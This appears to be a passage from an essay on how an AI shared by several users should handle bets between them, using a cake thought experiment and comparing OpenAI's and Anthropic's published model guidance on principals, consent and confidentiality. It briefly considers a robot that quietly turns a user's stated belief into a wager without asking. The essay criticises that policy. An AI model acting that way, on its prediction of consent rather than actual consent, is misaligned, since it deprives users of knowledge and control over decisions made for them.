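They answer separately. If both say yes after reading this, the robot carries out the wager, and one of them goes without cake. The outcome is the same as under bet-settling, but the robot hasn't searched their opinions for something to bet on, and the loser keeps the same influence over the next decision.

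This arrangement keeps much of what Critch wanted from bets, because Alice and Bob can still openly agree to the wager when an even split wouldn't persuade them to share a robot. They give up the gains they expect from the many small bets that nobody would think to discuss, which are also the bets that people would otherwise agree to without knowing it.

If the robot cuts the cake in half, Alice and Bob could still bet on their own by agreeing that the loser will give their half to the winner. They would need the robot only if they didn't trust each other to hand over the cake. Trust may be a minor worry for a couple, but two governments with no court above them might badly want an AI to enforce their bets, and their stakes could be much larger.

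If the robot asks for explicit agreement to every trivial wager, people will start saying yes without reading. It should ask only about a few large wagers and not make the rest. A minister's agreement also gives little protection to citizens who don't share the minister's beliefs, so an AI that serves a country would need stricter limits on what the people who approve its bets can stake.

### What developers tell their models

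Leading AI companies publish guidance on how their models should treat the people they serve. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced a new version of its guidance in October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its model Claude.

OpenAI and Anthropic both distinguish principals by role. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers direct their applications within those limits, and users direct the model's work within what the developers allow. Anthropic distinguishes between itself, the operators who build on its models, and end users.

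Alice and Bob are both users, so ranking a developer's instructions above a user's doesn't determine whose belief about a cake the model should act on, or whether it may settle a bet between them. A developer who builds a household assistant on OpenAI's models could supply a rule, such as requiring both users to agree before any wager. Otherwise the model has to use its own judgment, as OpenAI wants it to do when its instructions don't cover a case.

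Some of OpenAI's guidance for serving a single user would favour open bets over hidden ones. In an example that Infobae reports, a model helping someone compare job offers may use priorities the person mentioned earlier, provided that it shows these assumptions and lets the person correct them. A policy that quietly turns Alice's 90% into a stake wouldn't meet that standard. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* reports that the model must never mistake its prediction of what a user wants for a decision the user has made. By that rule, a model that predicts Alice and Bob would both accept the wager still has to ask them. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that models should be open about what they know and don't know, which supports stating a forecast before the bet.

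In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and teach little about difficult cases. AIs shared by several people would supply difficult examples. Clubic describes a rule against passing on what a user says in private. For instance, if a user mentions a pregnancy to the model, it shouldn't tell her colleagues when it writes to them about changing a restaurant booking.

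Suppose Alice privately tells the robot about the baker's order, and Bob then asks to bet on green. Warning him would betray her confidence, and carrying out the bet would help her take his half. The robot could refuse without giving a reason, but if it refuses only when it knows something, its refusal gives the secret away. It would do better to tell them both, before either confides anything, that it will handle a bet only if they both agree to share with each other whatever they have told it about the subject.
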